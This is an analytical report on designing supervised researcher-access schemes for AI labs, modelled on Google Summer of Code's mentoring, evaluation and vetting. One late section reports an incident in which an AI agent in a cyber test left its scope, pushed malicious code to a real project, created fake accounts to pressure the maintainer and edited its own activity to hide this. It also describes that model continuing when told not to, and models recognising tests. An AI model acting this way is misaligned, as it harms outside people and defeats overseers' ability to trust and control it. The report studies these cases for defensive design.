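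The organisation then applies its choice to selection, mentoring and evaluation. A prohibitionist would test what applicants can do without AI, while an advocate would test whether they notice when AI is wrong. Finally, the organisation assigns each check and estimates how much of this work its mentors can handle. If review queues grow or mentors keep missing conversations, it can limit how many submissions each contributor can have open or take fewer people the next year. Nobody has yet studied whether organisations that use AIM keep more of their mentors.

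A lab could adopt the pragmatist's rule. A researcher might use AI to write the code for a probe, then explain on a call what result would count against the hypothesis and why the test prompts differ enough from the training prompts. An access scheme is meant mainly to produce sound findings, so who writes the code matters less than it does in GSoC. The researcher's understanding may matter more, because under staged access the supervisor's approval also gives the researcher the next level of access to the model. Someone who can't explain an experiment that reads activations shouldn't be allowed to change activations, even if the code works.

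### Strain across the programme

The volume of submissions became a problem before the 2026 season's proposals were due. Google's *GSoC Community Discussion* (2026), a message to mentors ahead of a meeting on 5 March, mentioned an organisation that had turned off GitHub, where it hosted its code, for a few days because too many unannounced changes were arriving. SW360 introduced acceptance criteria because it had set none the year before and the number of proposals had become "impossible to manage".

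In their May 2026 message, the administrators called the current mechanics unsustainable and announced a survey and a June meeting about "possibly considerable adjustments". In the meantime, they reminded mentors that they could remove contributors who had oversold their skills, as the Eclipse Foundation's copy shows. Google might allow a substitute if the organisation reported the problem by 9 May, more than two weeks before coding began. Removing such a contributor early saves a mentor from spending the whole summer on a project that was never going to work.

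Some of the strain on mentors has causes other than AI. In 2024, before the jump in applications, 25 organisations missed 31 evaluations between them. Google told mentors that this was four to five times as many as in any earlier year, although the form takes about ten minutes to fill in. The programme had 1,220 contributors with up to two evaluations each, so mentors missed little more than 1% of evaluations and nearly all met their deadlines.

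The Rust Project found its AI-generated submissions manageable in 2026, but it turned down some great proposals, largely because it had too few mentors. *Google Summer of Code 2025*, a review by one of the administrators for the database project PostgreSQL, makes a similar complaint and asks for more mentors rather than more applicants. PostgreSQL received 213 applications, requested nine slots and got seven, and all seven contributors passed. Extra mentors alone would not have let PostgreSQL run more projects that year, because Google granted fewer slots than it requested.

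Paying the reviewers doesn't remove the problem. Google's bug bounty for its open-source software pays outsiders who find and privately report security flaws. Markovic (2026) reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that the company stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the programme on 1 October 2026. Google blamed a sharp rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid, which had swamped its engineers and open-source maintainers. It promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 and directed researchers to its other reward programmes. GSoC can't easily suspend submissions in the same way, since its purpose is to bring in outsiders.

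### How many projects a team can supervise

A simple formula shows how extra checking reduces the number of places:

projects = supervisors × weekly hours ÷ (teaching hours + checking hours per project)

As an invented example, suppose ten supervisors each have six hours a week, for a total of 60. If each project needs five hours of teaching a week and no separate checking, they can support 60 ÷ 5 = 12 projects. If each project also needs three hours of checking, they can support only seven (60 ÷ 8 = 7.5). Three hours is a high assumption. If the mentor's estimate of an extra 30% applied to all five hours, each project would need 6.5 hours and the supervisors could support nine.

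The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that supervisors can share projects freely. A project needs eight hours of supervision, so a supervisor with six hours can't take one on alone. If the ten supervisors work in fixed pairs, each pair has 12 hours, enough for one project with four hours left over.

| Weekly hours per project | Hours shared freely | Five fixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (teaching only) | 12 projects | 10 projects |
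| 6.5 (30% more) | 9 projects | 5 projects |
| 8 (three hours of checking) | 7 projects | 5 projects |

With fixed pairs, the number of projects halves as soon as each one needs more than six hours, because a pair can no longer take two. In its letter to new organisations, Google recommends requesting one slot for every two mentors, which would also give ten mentors five projects. That leaves a good deal of slack, which is useful because a new organisation can't predict how much help its contributors will need, and one of the two mentors may fall ill.

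Keeping all 12 projects at eight hours a week each would take 96 hours of supervision. The scheme could recruit six more supervisors or ask the existing ten for almost ten hours each instead of six. Asking for more hours would avoid the work of recruiting, but it's more likely to drive supervisors away.

### Reading 300 proposals

Somebody has to read the proposals before supervision begins. Suppose a lab scheme receives 300, and two people spend 20 minutes each on every proposal. That takes 200 hours, or 20 hours for each of the ten supervisors. The team has 720 hours over a 12-week season. If the reading comes out of those hours, 520 remain, enough for five projects instead of seven at eight hours a week each.

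A quick first pass would reduce the reading time. The Processing Foundation, which supports software for making art with code, had two to five people review each finalist and semi-finalist proposal in a season when it won six slots. If the lab's supervisors spent five minutes on each of the 300 proposals, then had three people spend half an hour on each of the best 40, the reading would take 25 + 60 = 85 hours. Fifteen one-hour interviews would bring the total to 100 hours, half the time needed to read everything closely, and would leave time for six projects.

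A supervisor can spot a badly written proposal in five minutes, but AI has made such proposals rare. A quick review could therefore keep polished proposals that lack substance and reject a good idea explained clumsily. The short task on an open model suggested earlier would be a safer first filter, provided software could score the results. Once designed, it would also take very little of supervisors' time, though applicants would have to spend hours on it.

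### Where the next mentors come from

GSoC replaces some departing mentors with people it has trained. Xing and colleagues, citing a 2014 study by Trainer and others, report that some contributors later return as mentors. Several of PostgreSQL's mentors in 2025 were former GSoC contributors, and Google encourages organisations to invite their contributors to mentor in future seasons. Google doesn't let former mentors become contributors.

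If two of the ten supervisors in the illustration leave each year, one in six participants would have to return as a supervisor to replace them if there are 12 projects, and two in seven if there are seven. Extra checking makes it harder to maintain the number of supervisors because it leaves fewer participants to recruit from and probably causes more supervisors to leave.

GSoC had about 350 fewer mentors and administrators in 2026, by Google's count, than Taylor and colleagues counted in 2025. To make up the difference, another 350 of the 2025 contributors, more than a quarter of them, would have had to return as mentors or administrators. Burnout may explain part of the decline, but Google also admitted fewer contributors in 2026, so organisations needed fewer mentors.

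Former contributors to open-source projects can easily return as mentors. Under GSoC's rules, anyone aged 18 or over who contributes to an organisation's project can mentor for it, with a few exceptions such as people in countries under American embargo. A former contributor can therefore mentor while holding a job almost anywhere in the world. At an AI lab, a supervisor who can see and approve work on model internals would normally be an employee. An outside researcher who finishes a project there has the experience to supervise others but isn't authorised to do so, and their knowledge of the lab's systems goes out of date soon after they leave.

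Labs can hire such people. More than 35% of past Anthropic fellows later joined the company. If that held for all of its 200-odd fellows, about 70 would join, more than enough to replace two supervisors a year. But people who join the company stop being outside researchers, and it will usually have hired them to do something other than supervise.

### Supervision as part of a lab job

Sixty hours of supervision a week would take the equivalent of one and a half full-time employees, which is not much for a lab. But few employees know the internals of a new model well, and they are busiest around a release, when outsiders may most want to study it. A manager can also reassign a supervisor at short notice, much as some of Rust's mentors lost their funding.

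Fellowships show that labs find time for mentoring when they value the result. At four hours a week for 17 weeks, each Anthropic fellow would take 68 hours of a mentor's time, and 200 fellows would take 13,600 hours, or about seven years of full-time work. This total is only a rough guide, because the four hours come from the top of Google's estimate for GSoC. An access scheme with ten supervisors, each giving six hours a week for 12 weeks, would take 720 hours. But fellows work on the company's own research priorities, and a manager may be less generous with staff time for a study that could embarrass the company. The scheme would also need time from many of the same people who mentor fellows.

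MATS, an independent programme that trains AI safety researchers, splits supervision between mentors, who are established researchers, and research managers, whom it employs to help participants plan their projects and deal with problems that don't need the mentor's expertise. If a manager took over two of the five teaching hours in the illustration, each project would need six supervisor hours instead of eight, and the team could support ten projects instead of seven.

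A lab could also employ two people mainly to supervise, for 30 hours a week each. GSoC organisations, which depend on volunteers, could rarely afford this. These supervisors would be easier to reach and harder to pull away for a product launch. They might gradually lose touch with the newest models, so they would also need some time for research.

Labs would find it harder to provide a backup mentor. When a GSoC mentor disappears, any experienced member of the project can read the public code and take over. At a lab, the backup would need the same permissions as the supervisor and enough knowledge of the study to approve the next step. A delay would also be more serious, because the first four stages on the ladder of access described earlier last ten working days each. A supervisor who didn't reply for five working days would use up half a stage.

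GSoC contributors also get help that the formula leaves out. The letter to new organisations tells mentors to make all communication public, and contributors can get answers in the project's chat from anyone who is online. A researcher working on confidential internals can't ask questions publicly. Labs could set up a private channel for everyone in the scheme, but participants studying different models might not be allowed to see each other's questions, so the supervisor would have to answer more of them.

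### Supervisors from outside the lab

Much of a supervisor's advice doesn't depend on inside knowledge of the lab. After discussing the design and looking at summary results, an experienced interpretability researcher at a university can judge whether a probe has a proper control or whether an ablation removed more than intended. But only the lab can explain how its model differs from open ones, fix its systems and approve what leaves them.

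If outside supervisors took over the five hours of teaching, the lab's staff would only have to do three hours of checking for each project. If the two supervisors on each project also spent an hour a week keeping each other informed, the lab's 60 hours would support 15 projects, about twice as many as before. Those projects would also need 90 hours a week from outside supervisors, or 15 people giving six hours each. Lab staff time would no longer limit the number of projects, but the scheme would have to find and pay 15 specialists in a small field, many of whom already have students of their own.

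Outside supervisors also have the advantage of not working for the company whose model is under study. They could tell a researcher that an unwelcome result was sound, or press the lab when it was slow to answer. But they would have conflicts of interest too, since some would hope for grants or jobs from the lab and others might compete with the researcher to publish first.

This arrangement would also restore some of GSoC's cycle of participants becoming mentors. A former participant who can't supervise as a lab employee could supervise from outside, provided the scheme kept their vetting current and gave them enough access to stay familiar with the systems. Each extra person with access would make leaks harder to prevent, so it would be safer to show outside supervisors summary results and limit raw activations to the few who need them.

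### Using AI to check the work

AI agents could do part of the checking, since a study of a model is mostly code and data. An agent can rerun the analysis on new material, look for errors in the code and test whether the result depends on one arbitrary choice. This works better for an access scheme than for GSoC, where a mentor also has to find out what the contributor has learned. If AI reduced the three hours of checking to one, the ten supervisors could support ten projects instead of seven.

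GSoC mentors found that automated reviews helped with syntax but missed problems specific to the project, which are common in new methods for reading a model's internals. An agent may confirm that a probe detects with 90% accuracy whether a model recognizes it is being tested, but miss that all the test prompts were longer than the others and the probe had only learned to measure length. The mentors in the study made the final decision themselves, and lab supervisors should too.

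A lab would naturally use its own model as the reviewer, but that would be awkward if the researcher was studying whether the same model deceives people. If the lab used a rival company's model instead, it would have to send its activations to a competitor. It could avoid both problems by running another developer's open-weight model on its own computers, though that model might be somewhat less capable.

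Researchers will use AI too, and it may increase their submissions faster than it speeds up checking. If an AI assistant cuts the time to check each experiment to a third, but researchers submit three times as many, checking still takes three hours a week. A scheme could adopt AIM's limit on open submissions and let each researcher have, for example, two results awaiting review at a time. Researchers would then have to choose which experiments were worth a supervisor's time.

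## What passing the evaluations shows

Twice in every GSoC project, the mentor has to turn weeks of reviews and conversations into a single grade, pass or fail.

### Two forms and a link

The first evaluation of a standard 12-week project comes after six weeks. According to Google's guide for mentors, contributors should have finished 40–50% of the project by then if they want to pass. The mentor fills in an online form and grades only the work done before the evaluation period opened. Under Google's 2025 rules, each organisation sets its own criteria, and its administrator can overrule the mentor by submitting a new form before the deadline.

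Mentors have some room for judgement. In July 2025 Google told them that being behind schedule is very different from having worked only 20 hours in six weeks on a 350-hour project, when about 175 hours would be on pace. A contributor who started slowly but now works steadily can pass, but mentors should not give credit for work the contributor might do later.

At the end, the contributor submits a link to a public page that describes what they did, which code the organisation has merged into its software, and what remains to be done. A contributor who doesn't submit the link on time fails, whatever grade the mentor gave. Failing either evaluation ends the contributor's place in the programme and forfeits the payment due. Contributors may not put "GSoC contributor" on a CV until they have passed.

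### Nearly everyone passes

Google's *Statistics* gives a success rate of 92.91% for the 1,213 contributors of 2024, so about 86 people did not succeed. The rate was 80% in the first season, 87.4% in 2022 and 93.48% in 2023. Contributors may have improved, mentors may have become more lenient, or longer schedules may have saved some projects, but the totals don't show which.

Individual organisations report similar results. The Rust Project (2025) reports that 18 of its 19 projects succeeded that year, and the Apache Software Foundation reports 25 of 27. In *Google Summer of Code 2026 Wrap-up*, Allen (2026) reports that three of the four projects at Haskell, a programming-language community, succeeded. With four projects, one failure lowers the success rate to 75%, so a small organisation's figure for one year means very little.

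Google's guide nonetheless advises mentors to fail a contributor early when in doubt. It says that more than 80% of the contributors whom mentors report as marginal at or before the first evaluation eventually fail or withdraw. Google gives no dates or counts for this figure, and it is partly self-fulfilling, because the mentor who calls someone marginal usually also decides the grade. If it held in 2024, when 86 contributors failed or withdrew, mentors considered at most about 107 contributors marginal by the midpoint, or fewer than one in eleven.

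Some struggling students recover. The guide describes a student with limited English who repeatedly got stuck and didn't ask for help, while his mentor was too busy to notice. The organisation came close to failing him at the midterm, but instead it brought in a second mentor and discussed progress with him every day. He also put a part-time job on hold, and by the final evaluation he had met all the required goals. The midterm helped because it forced everyone to talk about a problem they had neglected, but helping him took a second volunteer's time.

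Mentors who follow the advice to fail students early may harm their own organisation. Drupal, which makes website-building software, keeps a public record of its passes and failures because Google's application form has required them from returning organisations. In 2009 Google also said it gave more slots to organisations whose students had passed. A perfect record can also count against an organisation, since it may suggest lenient marking. But an organisation with one or two projects can hardly aim for a failure rate that suggests fair marking. Drupal's only project in 2022 passed, so its success rate was 100%, and a failure would have made it 0%.

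Google lets struggling contributors withdraw instead of failing, and either way they can apply again if they are still eligible. This makes it easier for a mentor to end a hopeless project, but the people who grade the work still have a conflict of interest, because their organisation benefits when the work passes.

At an AI lab, evaluations could be biased in either direction. A supervisor might pass a weak study because the researcher was pleasant to work with and the results made the model look good. But a lab could also fail a researcher who was about to document a serious flaw, which would end the researcher's access as well as the stipend. GSoC has little experience with unfair failing grades of this kind, because an organisation seldom gains anything from a contributor's failure.

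### After the summer

GSoC exists to bring people into open source, so whether students stay is a better test of it than the pass rate. Silva and colleagues drew a random sample of 866 students from the 2013 to 2015 seasons, found the projects that 406 of them had worked on, and identified 367 of those students in the projects' code records. They used survival analysis to estimate how long students kept contributing after GSoC ended. About 40% were still contributing after a month, 25% after six months and 15% after a year.

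Even these students did not necessarily contribute much. A student who contributed nothing for a year and then fixed one error would count as having stayed for a year. *How Long and How Much* (Silva, Wiese and colleagues, 2017), a companion study of the same sample, found that newcomers who lasted more than a year had contributed on a median of only 14 separate days since the programme ended. Google's lists up to 2015 named only 12 of the 367 students as mentors, although those from the last season had not yet had a chance to return.

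The sample includes students who failed, so it can't show whether passing predicts staying. It suggests that mentors often passed work that their organisation had not used. About 41% of the students had no code merged during the official coding period, yet 88–90% of students in the programme passed in those years. If the sample was typical, at least 29% of students passed without a merge in that period. The true share is probably lower, because the researchers matched contributions by a unique identifier and could have missed merged work whose identifier changed when a project rewrote or combined contributions.

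Later evidence on merging looks better. Popoola (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Pull Requests for Google Summer of Code*, examined 17,232 proposed code changes from the 2020 to 2023 seasons and found that projects had merged 85.7% of them. But Popoola collected the changes from links on contributors' own final pages, and of the 4,665 contributors Google accepted in those years, only 2,456 (about 53%) supplied usable links. Contributors with little to show would have been less likely to appear in the sample, and those who did appear could choose which changes to list.

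For research access, a follow-up after a year could check whether other people have reproduced the findings and whether the lab has acted on them. This would be more useful than counting how many researchers came back for another project.

### What a pass could justify at a lab

A GSoC pass is evidence that someone kept in touch, worked steadily and delivered roughly what they had promised. A lab could reasonably rely on it when deciding whether to give a researcher more time, a larger computing budget or a second project at the same level of access. It could also support the step from an open model to sampling the lab's own model on the ladder of access described earlier, because a careless researcher at that level would mostly waste effort.

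For approved computations on activations, the supervisor would also need to judge whether the experiment made sense, because a researcher can be punctual and productive while testing the wrong thing. For raw activations and gradients, a pass should count for almost nothing, because someone planning to steal the model would also have good reason to meet deadlines.

When nearly everyone passes, a pass can't change the odds much in any case:

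odds that a researcher is careful after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of careful researchers ÷ pass rate of careless ones)

Suppose 90 of 100 researchers are careful and 10 are careless, and 98% of the careful ones pass but only half of the careless ones do. These numbers are invented, but they give an overall pass rate of 93%, close to GSoC's. The careless share would fall from 10% of all the researchers to a little over 5% of those who pass. That improvement is enough to justify giving someone who passes a bigger computing budget, but it would be a poor basis for showing them the most sensitive parts of a model.

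A scheme should therefore separate two decisions. The supervisor would decide whether the researcher had done the work, and so whether they would be paid and could continue. Someone responsible for security, with advice from the supervisor, would decide whether the next step needed wider access and whether the lab could grant it safely. If one grade settled both, a supervisor worried about security might fail a good study. Researchers would also have a reason to invent a need for wider access, because staying at the same level would look like failure.

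### When a study is complete

Passing an evaluation shouldn't depend on a positive finding. A GSoC contributor can usually describe the finished product in the proposal, but a researcher can't promise that a pattern in the model's activations will turn out to cause anything.

Some GSoC projects have been open-ended. One of Rust's 2025 projects was about safety contracts, the conditions that code must meet to run safely. The mentors deliberately left its scope and direction open. The contributor added one feature to the compiler but spent most of the project investigating how to express a harder kind of condition, and wrote up the results as a design proposal. The Rust Project counted this as a success even though most of the work was preparation for later changes.

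For a study of a frontier model, a supervisor could mark the work complete if it met these conditions:

- The researcher answered the question in the proposal, or showed why the available access could not answer it.
- The researcher ran the planned analysis and recorded any changes to the plan, with reasons.
- A check on a case with a known answer showed that the method could have found the effect.
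- Another person reran the main analysis and got the same result.
- The researcher wrote a report that stated the result and its limits.

The third condition matters most when a study finds no effect. A researcher who samples 300 replies and finds no dangerous one can be 95% confident only that the model gives such replies less than about 1% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. That is a useful finding, but a supervisor should send back a report that mistakenly concludes the model gives no dangerous replies.

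The table applies the conditions to hypothetical outcomes of the study in which a researcher suppresses a pattern linked to recognising tests and checks whether the model behaves worse.

| Outcome | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model misbehaves, and a rerun confirms it | Complete | The finding is positive and reproducible |
| Nothing changes, but the method works on an open model with a planted pattern | Complete | The null result is informative |
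| Nothing changes, and nobody has tested the method | More work needed | The method may be too weak to find anything |
| The probe turns out to measure prompt length, and the researcher documents the mistake | Complete | The study failed honestly, and others can avoid the same error |
| The model misbehaves once, but a rerun finds no effect, and the report omits the rerun | Fail | The report hides evidence against its claim |
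| The lab withdraws the model in week six | Interrupted | The researcher could not finish |

GSoC evaluations have no grade for interrupted projects. Organisations can extend a project to as much as 22 weeks if they change the dates before the evaluation period opens. A lab could likewise give more time to a researcher who lost two weeks to a broken system. If the model never becomes available again, the researcher should keep the payment already earned and the right to publish partial results.

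The midpoint standard of 40–50% completion would also need to change, because progress toward finding a causal effect can't be measured as a percentage. The standard for week six might instead be a working method, a successful check on a known case, and an updated plan for the remaining weeks. The supervisor should discuss these with the researcher live, whether by phone, online or in person, as Google already tells mentors to do with contributors.

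### Publishing the results

GSoC contributors must publish their code under an open licence, so anyone can read it and judge whether the mentor was right to pass it. If a lab ran a similar programme, outsiders might see only the grade.

Labs usually deal with outside evaluators through private contracts, so their publication terms are hard to compare. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes a system in which the companies control the terms of outside evaluation, including limits on reporting. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing independent evaluators inside their organisations with "employee-like" privileges to examine models before release. By November, tensions over publishing the findings were already threatening the evaluators' independence, which suggests that deep access to a model doesn't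 include a right to publish.

The labs may also have a different purpose. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm a developer's own evaluations or claims "in appropriate contexts". A confidential report to the developer could do that, but it would be of little use to an academic who needs to publish or a reader who wants to know whether the developer's claims are true.

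Some restrictions are reasonable. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests measures such as confidentiality agreements, limits on copies kept elsewhere, and rules for storing and deleting notes. It also proposes that both sides agree on access rights before work begins, which makes it harder for a developer to restrict access after a worrying discovery. It warns that overly strict terms could stop evaluators from following up on unexpected findings.

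These terms mainly protect confidential material, so a scheme would need a separate clause to protect the researcher's conclusions. For example, the lab could have 30 days to review a paper and ask the researcher to remove specific details, such as raw activations or working instructions for defeating a safeguard. The lab would have to give a reason for each request, and an outside reviewer would settle disagreements. If the lab didn't reply in time, the researcher could publish. The lab could add a response to the paper but could not change the findings. A dangerous flaw that the lab had not yet fixed might justify a longer delay, with a fixed end date.

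The deadline matters because a delay can mislead readers even if the lab never blocks a paper. Suppose ten studies finish on the same day and five find fault with the model. If the lab clears the five favourable studies in 30 days and the five critical ones in 180, only the favourable studies will be public for five months. During that time, the lab could release the model and customers could adopt it.

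Readers also need to know the conditions of a study. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a page from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends as much transparency as possible by default, with enough detail for others to judge an evaluation's quality and, where feasible, repeat it. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that evaluation reports include a standard summary of who did the work, its scope and methods, what access they had, and how the process was protected and reviewed. Most of the existing reports it analyzed left out important facts such as conflicts of interest and the type of access. When a lab supervises a study, the summary should also list what the lab asked the researcher to remove.

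### Grading the lab

GSoC contributors also evaluate their mentors and organisations. According to Google's guide for contributors, only Google's administrators can see most of the answers, but the organisation's administrators can also see answers to a few clearly marked questions. Only the final evaluation is mandatory for contributors. On the 2025 schedule, they submitted it the week before mentors entered final grades, so they could report neglect before learning whether they had passed.

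This works because Google can act on a complaint, for example by not inviting the organisation back. If a lab ran its own access scheme, researchers would have to send complaints about the lab to the lab itself, so an outside administrator should collect the forms.

The most useful questions would be factual. Did the researcher receive the promised access, and when? How many working days did each approval take? Did the model change during the study? Did anyone at the lab ask for a different conclusion? The administrator could check many of the answers against system records, which would make the results harder to dismiss as a disappointed researcher's opinion.

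Keeping the answers anonymous would be harder than in GSoC. In the earlier illustration, Lab B had only two researchers, so it could guess which of them had complained. The administrator could publish figures on delays and refusals every year, but combine personal comments from several years before releasing them. Google sends organisations follow-up questionnaires six months and a year after the programme. An access scheme could send similar ones to researchers, who may speak more freely once the lab no longer controls their grade. Those hoping for a job or a second project at the lab might still hold back.

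### Appealing a grade

Under Google's rules, its staff may reconsider a grade and a stipend dispute may go to arbitration, but the rules give no grounds, deadline or procedure for an appeal. This gap is tolerable in GSoC, but it matters more at a lab, where a researcher who fails an evaluation loses access to the model as well as the stipend.

An appeal should go to someone outside the lab, who could overturn a grade if the supervisor had ignored the agreed criteria, if the lab's delays had caused the missed deadline, or if the supervisor appeared to have failed the researcher for an unwelcome finding. The lab would have to preserve the researcher's code, data and version of the model during the appeal so that the researcher could resume work if it succeeded. Waiting ten working days for a decision would take up about a sixth of a 12-week project, and the scheme should add that time back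 after a successful appeal.

The lab should still be able to suspend access immediately if it suspects a security breach. An appeal panel that includes a security specialist could then examine the evidence in confidence. If the panel found no breach, it could restore access. If the lab still refused, the panel could state publicly that the study had ended for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research.

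## When a participant may be hostile

A lab can suspend a researcher when it suspects a breach, but someone who joined to steal will try not to look suspicious. GSoC makes little effort to find such people, which is usually reasonable for open-source software.

### What GSoC checks

Under Google's 2025 rules, contributors must be at least 18 and have the right to work in the country where they live. The rules exclude residents of countries under American embargo and anyone else barred by sanctions or export controls. They also exclude employees of Google or the host organisation, close relatives and housemates of that organisation's mentors, and people who have already taken part twice.

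Google can ask for proof of eligibility and may remove anyone who doesn't supply it within two business days. A contributor who lied about their country of residence loses the stipend and can never take part again. The rules also forbid sending proposals through several accounts or submitting work that isn't original.

These checks establish whether Google may lawfully pay someone and whether that person is the kind of newcomer the programme is meant for. The eligibility rules don't require a criminal-record check, references or a list of other employers. Organisations receive less information than Google does, only the proposal, an email address and a display name chosen by the applicant. Someone who gave their true age and address while secretly working for a foreign intelligence service would meet every condition.

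Mentors worry more about contributors who disappear, copy other people's code or do poor work. The evaluations deal with those problems fairly well.

### Why open source can take the risk

A new contributor normally can't change an organisation's software alone. They propose a change, and a maintainer (someone responsible for the software) reads it before it becomes part of the program. Anyone can inspect the code later, and the project keeps a record of every earlier version. If a contributor adds a harmful function in June and somebody notices in August, the maintainers can remove it and release a corrected version.

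The protection review offers depends on the reviewer having time and looking for deliberate flaws. Most reviewers look for honest mistakes, and a deliberate flaw can be mistaken for one. Review also becomes lighter as a contributor earns trust, and the most trusted contributors can approve their own changes.

### The xz backdoor

XZ Utils is a free compression tool. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), nearly 30,000 software packages in the Debian and Ubuntu versions of Linux used it. Its lead maintainer, Lasse Collin, worked on it as an unpaid hobby.

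In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan, presumably a pseudonym, began sending Collin small improvements. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) reports that Jia Tan went on to write more than 500 patches for several projects. Meanwhile, other accounts complained that Collin was too slow. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* quotes one that asked in June 2022, "Why wait until 5.4.0 to change maintainer?" *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) found from the project's records that Jia Tan was merging changes alone by that December. The Intercept (2024) reported that Jia Tan had become co-maintainer and no longer needed approval.

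Two releases, on 24 February and 9 March 2024, contained a backdoor that would have let an attacker run commands on affected servers without logging in. Tukaani's *xz backdoor*, Collin's account, states that Jia Tan created and signed both. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor by accident, according to bad.technology's *XZ Utils Backdoor*. Debian went back to an older version on 28 March, 33 days after the first bad release.

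Freund could investigate because the software was open to anyone, but the project's own review had already failed. Jia Tan had worked on it for more than two years, roughly ten times the length of a standard GSoC project, and most of that work was useful. Jia Tan followed the path that GSoC hopes newcomers will take, from small fixes to regular work to maintaining the project. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) concludes that it remains hard to tell such a person from an enthusiastic honest contributor.

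An overworked supervisor at a lab could make the same mistake as Collin. If a researcher is always helpful and saves the supervisor time, it would feel rude to keep checking their work.

### The Minnesota patches

In 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, tested whether reviewers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, would notice deliberately flawed patches. They sent a handful under false names, without the reviewers' consent, and described the experiment in a paper on "hypocrite commits". They said they had always meant to warn the reviewers before any flawed code entered the kernel.

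In April 2021, after another member of the group sent patches that looked suspicious, the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman stopped accepting contributions from the whole university. Wu and Lu withdrew their paper. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board reported in May that kernel developers had rejected or ignored every invalid patch in the experiment. Developers also rechecked 435 contributions from the university and found that 349 were correct and 39 still needed fixing. The errors alone do not show that those 39 were attacks, because honest programmers also make mistakes.

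Wu and Lu wanted to publish a finding, and a background check would have shown that they were genuine academics. A researcher with access to a frontier model might similarly copy some activations to prove that the lab's controls were weak. The lab would then have to find out what else had left its systems. The kernel developers could reread all 435 contributions in the public record, but the lab would have no such record to search.

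Their response also excluded honest contributors at Minnesota because of a colleague's experiment, and volunteers spent time rereading mostly sound work.

### When the attacker is an AI model

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was measuring how well AI agents could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It had left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in nine of its 43 runs.

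In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said in several cases the attempts had failed only narrowly, because people were vigilant. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

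Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. AISI's explanation is that the model kept looking for ways to finish a hard task, and a faulty prompt sometimes made the task look impossible to finish by legitimate means. AISI had also not told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid manipulating people.

Reviewers stopped Mythos 5 and the Minnesota researchers, who were strangers to them, while Jia Tan succeeded after becoming a colleague. Three cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that review works best on participants who haven't yet earned enough trust to bypass it.

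Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the attack for AISI in a simulation. They stopped the model just before it submitted the malicious code and edited the summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

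An interview would therefore have made the model look better than it was, and a test can do the same. In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But the newer Claude models suspected much more often that someone was testing whether they act as intended. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

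The incident shows how an honest researcher could unknowingly bring a dangerous participant into an access scheme. Researchers will use AI agents to write code and run experiments, and vetting the researcher does not vet those agents. AISI was a trusted tester with good reasons for its permissive settings. Its monitoring flagged the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most of its work about two months later, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

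### Why a good record is weak evidence

Careless researchers are more likely to fail evaluations, but a patient attacker may pass them more often than even careful, honest researchers do. Honest people fall ill, take on too much or lose interest, while an attacker may have a salary, a team and no other duties.

Suppose that one applicant in 1,000 is hostile, that 95% of hostile participants pass the evaluation, and that 90% of honest ones do. All three figures are invented. The chance that someone who has passed is hostile is then

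P(hostile | pass) = (0.001 × 0.95) ÷ (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.90) ≈ 0.00106

A participant who passes the evaluation has about a 1.06 in 1,000 chance of being hostile, up from 1 in 1,000 beforehand. In a group of a million participants, 950 of the 1,000 hostile ones and 899,100 of the 999,000 honest ones pass, so 950 of the 900,050 who pass are hostile.

The increase is too small to make successful researchers suspect, but a lab that widened someone's access because they had passed would be relying on a test that had not reduced the risk. On the five-stage ladder of access described earlier, a researcher passes four such judgements before reaching raw activations. If the pass rates stayed the same each time, the chance that a researcher who reached that stage was hostile would be about 1.24 in 1,000.

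An evaluation lowers the risk only if hostile people fail it more often than honest ones. If just 45% of attackers passed, the chance would fall by half, to about 0.5 in 1,000. That pass rate might be realistic for impulsive thieves who can't do the research, but it is much less realistic for people prepared to work as long as Jia Tan did.

Requiring a long record does make an attack take more effort. Twelve weeks of competent interpretability research would deter most opportunists. The remaining attackers would be the most capable, however, and would receive the scheme's stipend.

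### What a cap on places does

GSoC's cap exists because money and mentors are limited, but a cap also affects the chance of letting in an attacker. If each participant has a probability *p* of being hostile and there are *n* places, then

P(at least one hostile participant) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one participant in 1,000 is hostile, the chance of having at least one among the 1,141 places of the 2026 season is 1 − 0.999¹¹⁴¹, or about 68%. With 20 places, it is about 2%. The table gives the results for other invented rates and for a scheme that offers 20 places a year for ten years.

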